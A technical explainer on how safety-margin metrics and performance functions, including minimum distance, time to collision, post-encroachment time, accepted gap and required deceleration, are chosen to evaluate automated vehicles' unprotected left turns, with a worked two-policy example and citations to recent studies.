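# Safety-margin metrics for automated driving manoeuvres, and how a performance function is chosen

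## The unprotected left turn and the idea of a performance function

In an automated vehicle (AV), software does the driving. One part of that software, the driving policy, decides what the vehicle does next. In many current systems, the policy is a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. Counting crashes gives limited information about a policy's safety, because crashes are rare and the count doesn't distinguish a turn that missed an oncoming car by ten centimetres from one that missed it by fifty metres. Engineers therefore also measure each run's safety margin, which is how far the run stayed from a collision. A run is one execution of a manoeuvre, on the road, on a test track or in simulation. The margin can be a distance, a time, a braking demand or a probability. A performance function is a rule that gives each run one such number, with a limit below which the run counts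 as a failure.

The term "performance function" comes from structural engineering, where it describes how far a beam or column is from failing. Applying it to driving requires decisions that a bridge engineer never faces, and most of them arise in the unprotected left turn. In this manoeuvre, a driver turns left across oncoming traffic that has priority, without a dedicated signal phase. The discussion assumes throughout that traffic drives on the right.

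### How the turn goes

Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, specify the turn as a sequence of steps. The AV's route calls for a left turn at a junction without a left-turn phase. The AV approaches and slows to a yield point, short of the oncoming lane, where it can stand without blocking anyone. It waits there until the signal permits movement, the crosswalk it will drive over is clear, and the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough. Once it accepts a gap, it crosses the conflict zone, where its path and the oncoming car's path cross. The turn is complete when the AV is centred in its new lane and has cleared the junction and the crosswalk.

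*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving test for AVs at the University of Michigan's Mcity track. One of its fourteen parts is the unprotected left turn. Each test case starts when the oncoming car begins to enter the intersection, and is defined by the distance between the two vehicles along the AV's heading and the oncoming car's speed. The testers treat the AV as a black box and do not control its speed. They also have to allow for two ways the turning AV can avoid a collision: it can brake and let the other car pass, or accelerate and clear the intersection before the car arrives. In plain car-following, only braking helps.

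The oncoming driver also has options, so some researchers model the encounter as a game. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes the usual form, in which the turning driver turns or waits and the through driver keeps going or slows down. Depending on the version, both choose at once or one moves first. They may collide if one turns and the other keeps going, and both lose time unnecessarily if one waits and the other slows.

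### Why it is hard for a learned policy

Shinde and colleagues give the unprotected left turn the highest safety load of the 21 driving behaviours they catalogue, because it combines gap-keeping, avoiding pedestrians and holding the vehicle stable through an arc. The rating is the judgement of three engineers at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, who offer it as an illustration. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) describes left turns as a prominent type of intersection crash and gives hidden traffic, complicated interactions and conflicting streams as the reasons. Robotaxis can be routed to avoid left turns, but in the same study a tight cap on the number of left turns per route substantially reduced both the demand served and the operator's profit.

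Hidden traffic is the most obvious difficulty. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a junction where an obstruction hides the turning AV from the through driver until the through car is 12 m from the conflict zone. At 15 m/s, a car covers that distance in 0.8 s. A surprised driver needs about 1.5 s to begin braking, according to the figure Liu and colleagues use, so the car would enter the zone before the brakes came on. It could stop in time only if it were travelling much slower than is normal at such junctions. The study concludes that the AV cannot guarantee a safe turn there, however well it drives.

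Even when an oncoming car is in full view, the AV has to infer what its driver intends. In the simulations of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), oncoming cars either held their speed or yielded, and the AV had to infer which before committing itself. One existing planner ended in deadlock, and another waited for cars unnecessarily. The study's proposed planner makes small movements to test the other driver's willingness to yield. It completed 20 runs with no collisions and a deadlock rate of 5%, or one run. Twenty runs can reveal that a planner gets stuck, but they are too few to tell whether it would collide once in a thousand runs.

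These difficulties affect any planner, but *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026; CARLA is a driving simulator) describes a further one for policies that learn by imitation. Training reduces the policy's error in situations that the human expert got into, but on the road the policy's own actions can lead it into different ones. If it stops a metre too far forward at the yield point, for example, few human recordings begin from there, so its next decision is a little worse, and the one after that starts from an even less familiar position. A low error on recorded data is therefore necessary for good driving but not sufficient.

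There is good recent evidence that this problem affects turns. *LaWanle* (2026) tested leading end-to-end models, which go from sensor data to a driving plan in one network. Models that turned well on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a single recorded moment, failed turns in closed loop, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next. The overall closed-loop score barely reflected these failures, because only 10–16% of failed episodes ended at a turn, and those episodes accounted for 8–12% of the lost score. The study therefore built a separate test of 269 turns.

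*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, found a larger share. The policy improved most in turns after further training, but left turns still scored lowest of eight scene types, at 0.72 out of 1, and 80 turn scenes accounted for half of the score that the policy still lost. The two shares need not conflict, since they come from different models and different sets of scenes. However, both studies count turns of every kind, and they include failures such as missing the turn and leaving the route, which are not near misses with other road users. The most relevant evidence here comes from a small sample. Of the ten at-fault front collisions that the openpilot-based policy had in left turns, nine were with crossing or oncoming traffic.

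### The performance function

Structural engineers have long had to judge things that seldom fail. They do not know the exact load that a column will bear, or the exact strength of its steel, so they treat these as random quantities and collect them in a list x. Then they write a function g(x) that is positive when the structure holds and negative when it does not. In the simplest case g is strength minus load. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, give both of its usual names, performance function and limit-state function. The probability of failure is then the total probability of all the x for which g comes out on the wrong side:

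P(failure) = P(g(X) < 0) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) < 0,

where f is the probability density of x. How to estimate that integral when failures are rare is a subject of its own.

Moustapha and colleagues count g = 0 as a failure, whereas here a run fails only when g is below zero. The difference hardly ever matters for a steel column, but it can in driving. The distance between two cars is never negative, so if g were that distance with a failure threshold of zero, a crash would give g = 0 and count as a pass. To avoid this, either the threshold has to be above zero or collisions have to be assigned a negative value.

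To use the idea on a left turn, let x be everything about the traffic that the AV does not control, including the oncoming car's distance and speed and whether its driver is inclined to yield. The driving policy is part of g, which is calculated by letting the policy drive in the traffic described by x and reducing the resulting run to a number. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) did this for a complete driving system on a simulated highway. They wrote f(x) for a measure of safety, with low values for dangerous runs, and estimated how often f falls to a threshold γ or below. Setting g = f − γ gives the engineers' form, except in how it treats the case f = γ. A large part of the method's appeal is that it works without anyone having to understand the neural network.

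Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022), in *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, come nearest to the left turn. Their AV waits at a T-junction to join a main road on which another car approaches at constant speed v. The AV pulls out from rest with acceleration a until it matches that speed. If the other car starts at distance D, the gap between the two shrinks by v²/(2a) before it stops shrinking, so the closest distance is

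d = D − v²/(2a), or zero if that is negative,

and g is d minus a threshold, for which they take the stopping distance of a typical vehicle. So far this is strength minus load again. But their AV also looks before it pulls out. If it detects the other car and predicts too small a gap, it stays where it is, and then there is no closest distance on the main road at all. Sadeghi and colleagues leave g undefined for these cases. It follows from their formula that failures occur only when the other car is beyond the range of the AV's sensors.

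Unlike a column, which cannot decline a load, an AV waiting to turn left can decline a gap. In the T-junction calculation, g is undefined for a run in which the AV just waits. Such a run does not count as a failure, but its probability stays in the total, so a policy that declines more gaps tends to get a lower failure probability, and one that never turns gets zero. Whoever writes g has to decide whether such a run counts as a success, is excluded from the count, or is penalised elsewhere.

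### What a graded number adds

The usual argument for a graded measure is that crashes are rare. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, point out that if only accidents count as unsafe, a safety argument rests on a very small sample with large statistical fluctuations, and that including near misses enlarges the sample. Road-safety researchers took this step long before there were AVs to test. General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts, rather than accidents alone, in 1968.

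A numerical margin also helps locate the boundary between safe turns and crashes. Suppose 200 simulated turns end without a crash. That record alone doesn't show whether a slightly faster oncoming car would have caused one. A margin that shrinks steadily as the car's speed rises suggests that it might, so the tester can try higher speeds next. Sadeghi and colleagues could measure the benefit in their T-junction because its exact failure probability is known to be 0.0382. They trained one statistical model on the values of g and another only on whether each case was a failure. The model trained on the values met its stopping rule after 81 evaluations on average and estimated the probability at 0.038. The yes-or-no model's estimate was also close, at 0.035, but was still too uncertain for the model to stop before it reached the cap of 150 rounds.

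This experiment used a formula with two inputs, which is much simpler than a driving simulator. Graded values of g help if g changes smoothly. Another model in the same experiment also used the values of g but filled in the undefined cases with a constant. It never met the stopping rule either, because the constant created an artificial jump in g that made the model's predictions inaccurate nearby.

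The size of g supports only limited claims, however. As Moustapha and colleagues note, only the sign of g is needed to identify failures. The failure probability does not depend on whether a successful run scored 0.5 or 50. A near-miss measure is useful only if low values are associated with crashes. Westhofen and colleagues call this validity, meaning how closely a measure tracks the actual probability and severity of accidents, and they say that it often holds only for the type of traffic situation the measure was made for.

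The Mcity test measures both collisions and how cautiously the AV drives. Liu and colleagues run each test case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the AV on that manoeuvre. They sort cases without a collision into five zones, from aggressive through normal to ultra-conservative. An AV that waits at the junction long after the road is clear falls into the cautious zones, but a crash count would miss it.

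### The choices that make up a performance function

Westhofen and colleagues review a large number of such measures and sort them by their properties. Several of those properties are decisions that somebody has to take, knowingly or not, before g exists. With one addition they come to five:

1. The quantity. It may be metres, seconds, the braking that somebody would have needed, or a probability of harm. The kind of scale matters as well as the unit: one can average seconds, but there is no average of "aggressive" and "normal", and a program that searches for the worst case needs values that it can at least put in order.
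2. The motion assumed for others. Many measures look ahead from a given moment, and for this they need a model of what the oncoming car will do. It may keep its speed, or brake, or do any of several things with different probabilities, and the model has to say how many seconds ahead it can be trusted. A measure that only reads off what happened in a finished run needs no such model.
3. The reduction to one number. A measure with a new value every tenth of a second gives a long series for a single turn. O'Kelly and colleagues keep the minimum. That is a natural choice, but it scores a moment's closeness and five seconds of it alike. Where there are several measures, somebody also has to combine them; in the Mcity test the worst one decides the zone.
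4. The failure threshold, which is the smallest margin that still counts as a success. Westhofen and colleagues warn that a limit suited to a human driver need not suit an AV.
5. Terms beyond safety. Shinde and colleagues judge every behaviour on compliance with rules, comfort and efficiency as well as safety. If these go into g, they counteract the reward for never turning. The price is that a negative g may then mean that the AV was slow or rough, when nobody was in danger.

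In structural work, physics can supply most of g, as it does for a buckling column. Even there, *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts choosing the random quantities and writing g first among the four steps of an analysis, before choosing a method, programming it and interpreting the result, and notes that early errors carry through to the final figure. Physics supplies less of g for a left turn. O'Kelly and colleagues describe an AV that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether it drove correctly depends on whom it endangered and on what the rule-writer thought to forbid. They conclude that one should measure safety on a continuous scale and stop trying to verify correctness. That seems right, but the value judgements that made correctness hard to define still have to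 be made, now as part of the five choices.

### A worked example

An AV is stopped at a yield point, about to turn left. The conflict zone is a 4 m by 4 m square. At time zero, a single oncoming car is 75 m from the zone, and it travels at a constant 15 m/s regardless of what the AV does. Its front bumper reaches the zone after 75/15 = 5.0 s. The car is 5 m long, so it must travel another 4 + 5 = 9 m to clear the zone, which takes 9/15 = 0.6 s. The car therefore occupies the zone from 5.0 s to 5.6 s.

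The AV is also 5 m long, and its front bumper starts 4 m from the zone. It accelerates at 2 m/s² to 4.5 m/s and then holds that speed. Its front bumper reaches the zone after √(2 × 4 / 2) = 2.0 s, and its rear bumper leaves the zone after 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 m. The AV reaches 4.5 m/s after 2.25 s and about 5.1 m, then covers the remaining 7.9 m in nearly 1.8 s, so it clears the zone 4.0 s after starting. Two policies drive the AV this way and differ only in when they start. Policy A starts at once and crosses ahead of the oncoming car, while Policy B waits until 5.0 s and crosses behind it.

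| Event | Oncoming car | AV with Policy A | AV with Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to move | already at 15 m/s | 0 s | 5.0 s |
| Front bumper enters the zone | 5.0 s | 2.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Rear bumper leaves the zone | 5.6 s | 4.0 s | 9.0 s |

The values are ordinary. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses 15 m/s (54 km/h) as the maximum speed in its left-turn simulation. Liu and colleagues use a length of 5 m for both vehicles, and the open-source system they tested took the turn at 3.61 m/s on an empty road, a little slower than the AV here. The input x consists of the same two quantities that Liu and colleagues vary from case to case, a distance and a speed, and is identical for both policies.

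Neither run ends in contact, so a crash count cannot distinguish A from B, and which one ranks higher depends on the performance function. A four-second plan like those NAVSIM scores, made at time zero, would cover all of A's crossing but end one second before B starts to move. The example leaves out a lot that makes the real turn hard. There are no pedestrians, nothing blocks the view, and the only oncoming car does not react.

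## Margins measured as distance and time

The only safety difference between Policy A and Policy B is how close each came to the oncoming car. Engineers mostly use five measures to express that closeness in metres or seconds: minimum distance, time to collision (TTC), post-encroachment time (PET), predicted PET and the accepted gap.

Westhofen and colleagues call such measures criticality metrics and divide them by how much of a run is needed to compute them. Scene-level metrics use the state of the road at one moment, usually with a prediction of what comes next, while scenario-level metrics use the record of a whole run. TTC, predicted PET and the accepted gap are scene-level metrics. PET is a scenario-level metric, as is minimum distance as computed here. Taking the lowest value of a scene-level metric over a run, for instance, turns it into a scenario-level metric, but the reverse conversion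 is not possible.

The worked example also assumes that the paths cross at right angles and that each vehicle fills the full 4 m width of its strip of road. Real cars are about 2 m wide, so the width assumption is conservative. It also simplifies the arithmetic, because the sides of the vehicles line up with the edges of the conflict zone.

### Minimum distance

Let d(t) be the shortest distance between the outlines of the two vehicles at time t. The minimum distance is then

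d_min = the smallest value of d(t) over the run.

The measure uses the complete paths, lengths and widths of both vehicles. For a finished run, it requires no assumptions about future motion.

With Policy A, the closest approach comes just before the oncoming car reaches the zone, when the AV has already left it and is driving away. At that stage the car's front bumper is 75 − 15t metres short of the zone, and the AV's rear bumper is 4.5t − 18.1 metres beyond it. These are two sides of a right-angled triangle, so

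d(t) = √((75 − 15t)² + (4.5t − 18.1)²).

The minimum distance is about 4.3 m, at t = 4.9 s, when the sides are 1.2 m and 4.1 m. With Policy B, the AV stands 4 m from the zone until the car arrives at 5.0 s. The AV then creeps forward and has covered 0.4 m by the time the car's rear bumper leaves the zone at 5.6 s, so the minimum distance is 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 m. If the cars were 2 m wide and centred in their strips, the minimum distances would be 5.5 m and 4.7 m respectively.

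By this measure Policy B came closer to a crash, which is hard to accept. Its 3.6 m mostly reflects the location of the yield point, where any waiting AV is about 4 m from every passing car. Policy A's 4.3 m is the distance to a car approaching the AV from behind at 15 m/s.

Distance does not account for speed. If both vehicles repeated the run with Policy A at half speed, they would pass through the same positions and the minimum distance would still be 4.3 m, but everybody would have twice as long to react. Westhofen and colleagues similarly reject the predictive form of this measure, the distance of closest encounter, for left turns because it takes too little account of the turning vehicle's state, such as its speed. The advantage of distance is that it is defined for every run, including one in which the AV never moves.

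### Time to collision

TTC is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and its usual formula is for one car following another:

TTC = (s − l) / (v − v₀),

where s is the distance between the two front bumpers, l is the length of the car in front, and v and v₀ are the speeds of the follower and the leader. If the follower is no faster than the leader, TTC is infinite. The formula needs only positions, speeds and one length, and it assumes that both cars hold their speed and heading.

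This one-dimensional formula can give false alarms when paths cross. Distances and speeds are measured along the oncoming car's lane, so an AV crossing the lane at right angles has zero speed and is treated as a stationary obstacle. At 4.5 s in the run with Policy A, the car is 7.5 m from the zone and travelling at 15 m/s, so TTC is 7.5/15 = 0.5 s. TTC reaches zero at 5.0 s, although the AV left the zone a second earlier.

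When Liu and colleagues tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe on left turns at the Mcity track, seven of 273 runs ended in a collision. All seven lay at the most aggressive end of the TTC scale, which should mark the worst runs, but so did seven runs without a collision, each with a minimum TTC and a PET of zero. In those collision-free runs, the smallest distance along the AV's heading was negative, so the vehicles overlapped lengthwise, and presumably only the sideways distance between them prevented contact.

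Treating each vehicle as a point in two dimensions causes the opposite error. Two points whose paths cross collide only if they reach the crossing at exactly the same time. Westhofen and colleagues find that TTC with a point model is therefore infinite in many scenes at intersections, a problem that Allen and colleagues described in 1978. In the run with Policy A, the centres of the two vehicles are on a collision course only at one instant, about 0.9 s after the AV starts.

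The repair is to give the vehicles their shapes. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, treat a collision as any overlap between two outlines and accept any model of how the vehicles will move. In the notation used above,

TTC(t) = the smallest τ ≥ 0 for which the predicted d(t + τ) is zero,

or infinity if there is none. They compared one-dimensional values with values from a three-dimensional version that includes slopes and curves. The one-dimensional TTC could be off by 300% when it was above 1.5 s, and by about 20% below that. So the simple formula is least reliable early on, when a warning would be most useful.

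One second after it starts, the AV with Policy A has covered 1 m and is moving at 2 m/s. At that speed, its rear bumper would need another 12/2 = 6 s to clear the zone, so it would clear at 7.0 s. The oncoming car reaches the zone at 5.0 s, so the predicted contact is 4.0 s away. The table repeats the calculation at later moments, and its last column gives the predicted PET.

| Time in the run with Policy A | Distance covered | Speed | Predicted to clear the zone at | TTC | Predicted PET |
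|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 7.0 s | 4.0 s | −2.0 s |
| 1.5 s | 2.25 m | 3.0 m/s | 5.1 s | 3.5 s | −0.1 s |
| 2.0 s | 4.0 m | 4.0 m/s | 4.25 s | infinite | 0.75 s |
| 2.5 s | 6.2 m | 4.5 m/s | 4.0 s | infinite | 1.0 s |

The AV is on a collision course only from about 0.4 s to 1.5 s, while it is still slow. TTC falls to its minimum of about 3.5 s just before the AV leaves that course, and is infinite a tenth of a second later. Policy B never puts the AV on a collision course. While the AV is stationary, the extrapolation keeps it stationary, and once it moves, it is always predicted to arrive after the car has gone.

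TTC thus ranks Policy B as safer but doesn't measure by how much. Anyone who builds a performance function from TTC must replace infinity with another value, and a constant would create the same kind of artificial jump as in the T-junction experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues.

The 3.5 s also depends heavily on the assumed motion. If the prediction holds the AV's acceleration constant instead of its speed, the AV clears the zone after √(2 × 13 / 2) = 3.6 s and is never on a collision course. That is too optimistic, because the AV stops accelerating at 4.5 m/s and actually clears the zone at 4.0 s. *HERMES* (2026), which describes a system for predicting conflicts at signalised intersections, notes that turning, yielding and braking there often break TTC's assumptions. It also cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which TTC performed worse at horizons beyond about two seconds. The lowest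 TTC with Policy A is nearly twice that long, so it is weak evidence of danger.

Westhofen and colleagues describe two alternatives to the lowest TTC that also reflect how long the danger lasted. Time exposed TTC measures how long TTC stays below a limit, and time integrated TTC also accounts for how far below the limit it falls. With an illustrative limit of 4 s, Policy A has an exposure of about 0.5 s and an integral of 0.14 s². Policy B scores zero on both, so these metrics at least replace its infinite TTC with a usable number.

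### Post-encroachment time and its predicted form

PET is the time between the first road user leaving the conflict zone and the second entering it:

PET = t_entry(second) − t_exit(first).

Post-encroachment time (PET) is calculated from the boundary of the zone and two clock readings, with no assumption about future motion. It is 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0 s for Policy A and 7.0 − 5.6 = 1.4 s for Policy B. Policy B is therefore safer by PET, whereas Policy A is safer by minimum distance.

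Road-safety engineers have long used PET for this kind of encounter. *PRISA* (2026), which describes a roadside lidar system for intersections, traces the practice to conflict-analysis software from the US Federal Highway Administration. That software computes TTC for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing conflicts.

PET depends on where the zone is drawn. In the example, extending the zone by 1 m on every side would cut Policy A's PET to 0.7 s and Policy B's to 1.1 s, with no change in the driving. PETs from two studies are comparable only if the studies define their zones in comparable ways.

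PET also does not reflect how the margin came about. Suppose the AV sets off at 1.5 s, too late for a safe turn, and clears the zone at 5.5 s. The oncoming driver takes 1.5 s to react, brakes at 3.7 m/s² from 3.0 s and enters the zone at 6.5 s. PET is 1.0 s, as with Policy A, but this time only the other driver's braking prevented a crash. Required deceleration would reflect that emergency braking. A last-second swerve can also result in an ordinary PET.

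Some studies calculate PET from a predicted arrival time instead of an observed one. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), people crossed in front of an automated vehicle on a fixed track. The study divided the vehicle's distance from the crossing point by its speed, which assumes that the vehicle holds its speed. For Policy A, this method gives the correct PET of 15/15 = 1.0 s, because the car is 15 m away when the AV clears the zone and continues at 15 m/s. In the braking case, it gives 0.7 s instead of the true 1.0 s. The pedestrian study could apply PET only when the person crossed in front of the vehicle, and TTC only when the two were on a collision course.

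PET is available only after the event, so an AV deciding whether to turn has to predict it. Predicted PET uses the same subtraction with predicted times. Westhofen and colleagues treat the vehicles as points and define it as the smallest difference |t₁ − t₂| between the times at which two vehicles are predicted to reach a common position. If velocities are assumed constant, this is called time advantage. They also give a scaled form, |t₁² − t₂²|, which reduces the weight of encounters that are still far off and therefore uncertain.

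For vehicles with length, the zone version is more practical. In 2020, Oh, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safe Decision and Control of Connected Automated Vehicles*, used it for an unprotected left turn at Mcity under the name "time of share":

time of share = predicted exit time of the AV − predicted arrival time of the oncoming car.

This measure is the predicted post-encroachment time (PET) with its sign reversed, for an AV that plans to cross first. A positive value means both vehicles are predicted to be in the conflict zone at the same time. The oncoming car's arrival time was calculated from the position, speed and acceleration it reported by radio.

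The last column of the table gives predicted PET for Policy A if both vehicles hold their speed. It rises from −2.0 s through zero to 1.0 s, without the jump to infinity that TTC makes at the same point. With Policy B, it falls from 3.7 s half a second after the AV starts to 1.9 s half a second later, and finally to 1.4 s. This smoothness helps a program search for dangerous cases. But the lowest value over the run with Policy A would be useless, because in the first half-second the AV is moving so slowly that it seems to need more than ten seconds to clear the zone.

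Oh and colleagues avoid that problem by predicting the AV's motion from its controller's planned trajectory, including the delay before the engine responds, instead of assuming a constant speed. Likewise, if the AV in the worked example planned its own acceleration correctly, predicted PET with Policy A would be 1.0 s from the start. The AV would then have to guess only the oncoming driver's behaviour.

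### The accepted gap

When the AV commits itself to the turn, the oncoming car is some distance D from the zone and travelling at speed v. In a single run the accepted gap is D in metres, or

gap = D / v

in seconds. The calculation assumes that the oncoming car keeps its speed. Policy A accepts a gap of 75 m, or 5.0 s. Policy B declines it and turns once the road is empty, so it has no accepted gap with a number attached.

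Westhofen and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for the smallest gap at which a model predicts that a driver will go. In that sense it describes a driver, and a single run can only bound it. Here, Policy A's limit is 5.0 s or less.

The gap is the time available to the AV, and PET is the part of it left over after the AV clears the zone. Under Policy A, the gap is 5.0 s and the AV needs 4.0 s to clear the zone, so PET is 1.0 s. A slower AV that accepted the same gap would have a smaller PET.

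Oh and colleagues had human drivers decide whether to turn in front of a car approaching at various distances and speeds, then fitted a line separating each driver's "go" and "wait" decisions. The lines differed considerably between two drivers, the bolder of whom was a race car driver. They then gave a simulated AV a gap on the race driver's line. The oncoming car was travelling at 12.5 m/s, and its front bumper was about 40 m, or 3.2 s, from the zone where the vehicles' paths crossed. The AV's planned trajectory cleared the zone in time, but a half-second response delay put both vehicles in it together. The time-of-share check would have prevented the AV from starting the turn.

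The gap is easy to confuse with TTC. Shinde and colleagues' specification of the left turn requires the AV to wait until the oncoming vehicle's TTC is at or above a set limit. Taken strictly, that rule would never hold back an AV stopped at the yield point, because a stationary AV outside the other car's path has an infinite TTC. The rule makes sense if TTC is replaced by the gap, which is the time until the oncoming car reaches the zone.

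### How the 2021 review sifts the candidates

Westhofen and colleagues judge metrics on eleven properties. Some are practical, such as whether the metric can be calculated while the vehicle is driving, which inputs it needs, and whether anyone has published limits for it. Sensitivity is the share of critical situations that the metric correctly identifies as critical, and specificity is the share of harmless situations that it correctly identifies as harmless. Reliability here means that a small change in the situation produces only a small change in the metric's value. TTC with Policy A fails that test when it goes from 3.5 s to infinity within a tenth of a second.

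No metric scores well on every requirement, so one proposal is for engineers to rank their requirements for a particular job and eliminate metrics one requirement at a time. The example used to demonstrate this is an unprotected left turn with one oncoming car. The job is to simulate many versions of this encounter, fit a statistical model to the metric's values, and search the model for the most dangerous versions.

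The selection starts with 43 metrics. Three are excluded because they concern pedestrians, and six because they are for car-following or motorways. Eight more, including time to collision (TTC), are excluded because they need a predicted collision, and a simple motion model may not predict one for long enough. Also excluded are metrics that apply only to actual collisions, those that give only a yes-or-no result, and several whose validity is poor or uncertain, including the distance of closest encounter. The accepted gap is excluded last, because there was no suitable model of how AVs accept gaps.

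Of the fourteen remaining metrics, only post-encroachment time (PET) and predicted PET are expressed in time, and none is expressed as a distance. The others measure acceleration or braking demand, jerk, collision energy or probability.

The review's verdict on TTC agrees with the worked example, where TTC has a finite value for little more than one second of a four-second turn. However, the review's ratings are expert judgement. It found no published evidence for many properties and calls for quantitative studies to confirm or refute the ratings. The result also applies to only one task. The review excluded TTC partly because of a preference for simple physical motion models, and describes it as a good choice for emergency braking on motorways. It kept PET for a task where PET is calculated after the simulation ends, but an AV waiting at a junction could not use it.

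Westhofen and colleagues advise combining several metrics at intersections, and later work agrees. *PRISA* favours TTC for following conflicts and predicted PET for crossing ones, which gives earlier warning than waiting for PET itself. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) goes further and keeps exposure, imminence, severity and persistence separate. TTC, gap time and predicted PET cover only imminence. It seems sensible to use them only for that, since none of them distinguishes a scrape at walking pace from a broadside at 15 m/s.

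*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The values of such measures come mainly from their built-in assumptions about motion, and nobody has directly calibrated them against observed collisions. Adding more metrics of the same kind would not solve this problem.

### Two-dimensional TTC in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on fixing flaws in TTC. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, start from a formula that Guo and colleagues published in 2023. The formula computes one TTC lengthwise and one sideways. Each value is valid only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment, and the result is the smaller valid value. This prevents false alarms in which a car is predicted to hit an AV that has already left its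 lane.

Guo's formula, however, assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which is least accurate when one crosses the other's path at right angles. Behera and colleagues rotate one vehicle's speed and dimensions into the other's frame of reference, and extend the method to lorries whose trailer points in a different direction from the cab. In 30 simulated cut-ins by a lorry, their measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 of 15 for the existing formula. The mean error in the predicted time of those collisions fell by about 20%. These tests were lane changes, with only a short additional analysis of a roundabout and a tight turn, so they don't show whether the method also improves predictions for left turns.

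Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a version of TTC that works at any angle. From each corner of one vehicle, they draw a line in the direction of its velocity relative to the other vehicle until it meets the other's outline. They repeat this with the vehicles swapped, then divide the length of the shortest line by the relative speed. In the run with Policy A at 1.0 s, the relative speed is √(15² + 2²) = 15.1 m/s and the shortest line is 60.5 m long, so TTC is 60.5/15.1 = 4.0 s, as in the table.

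They also provide some of the evidence on validity that the 2021 review found missing. They simulated five signalised junctions in Leeds twice, once with simple rule-based driver models and once with models learned from recorded traffic, and predicted crash frequencies from the lowest TTC in each conflict. The predictions were in line with police records for 2021 to 2023 when the simulation used the learned models, but were not meaningful when it used the rule-based models at their default settings. The formula was the same both times, so the difference came from how the simulated drivers behaved. Five junctions are a small sample, but the result suggests that a two-dimensional TTC can help predict real crash frequencies if the simulated traffic is realistic.

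All these versions extrapolate in a straight line, but an AV halfway through its turn follows an arc. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, hold the steering angle and acceleration constant, so the predicted path is curved. They move two rectangles forward in small time steps and stop when any corner of one comes close enough to any corner of the other. They applied this method to 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using data from self-driving test cars.

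The curved prediction suits a turn better, but the corner test can miss a side impact, which a badly judged left turn can produce. If the front of a 2 m wide car strikes the middle of a 5 m long AV at right angles, the nearest corners are 1.5 m apart at the moment of contact. A check for near-contact between corners would miss this collision, but the line-drawing method would detect it.

Even with better geometry, TTC is infinite when the predicted paths never bring two road users to the same place at the same time. This problem is most severe for pedestrians, who can change direction almost instantly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) tested TTC on a large set of simulated accident scenes. Of the pedestrians TTC marked as critical, 99% were labelled critical in the data,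 but TTC found only 3% of all the pedestrians with that label. The labels are deliberately cautious because one labelling rule allows a pedestrian to set off in any direction, so most of the missed cases need not have been near misses. Still, a person standing at the kerb of a crosswalk the AV is about to drive over has no speed to extrapolate, so TTC stays infinite until that person steps out.

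## Margins measured as braking demand and worst-case response

Two turns can have the same post-encroachment time (PET) even if the oncoming driver holds a steady speed in one and has to brake hard in the other. Measuring the margin as braking demand distinguishes them. It also lets an engineer ask what would happen if the AV broke down halfway across, or if the other driver did the worst thing one could reasonably expect.

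### Required deceleration

Required deceleration is the constant braking that a road user needs, from a given moment, to avoid a collision. For a car at speed v whose path stays blocked at a distance s, it is

a_req = v² / (2s).

A driver who needs a reaction time ρ before braking uses up a distance vρ first, so

a_req = v² / (2(s − vρ)),

and no braking is enough once vρ reaches s. If the obstacle will be gone after T seconds, the car only has to arrive later than that. Provided it is still moving by then, it needs 2(vT − s)/T².

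In the late start described under PET, the car was 30 m from the zone when its driver began to brake, and the AV needed another 2.5 s to clear the zone. The required deceleration was therefore 2(37.5 − 30)/2.5² = 2.4 m/s². The actual run with Policy A has the same PET, but its required deceleration is zero because the car never has to slow down.

The AV also has a braking demand, which is the deceleration it needs to stop short of the zone. With Policy A, this demand is 0.7 m/s² one second after the start and 2.6 m/s² at 1.5 s, and it passes 4 m/s² at about 1.6 s. From then until the AV clears the zone at 4.0 s, safety depends on the AV continuing to move or on the other driver braking.

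Suppose the AV stops suddenly in the zone because of a fault, and the oncoming driver starts to brake 1 s later. If the AV stops at 2.0 s, the oncoming car is 45 m away then and 30 m away when braking begins, so the driver must brake at 15²/(2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s² to stop in time. If the AV stops at 3.0 s, only 15 m remain when braking begins, and the driver must brake at 7.5 m/s².

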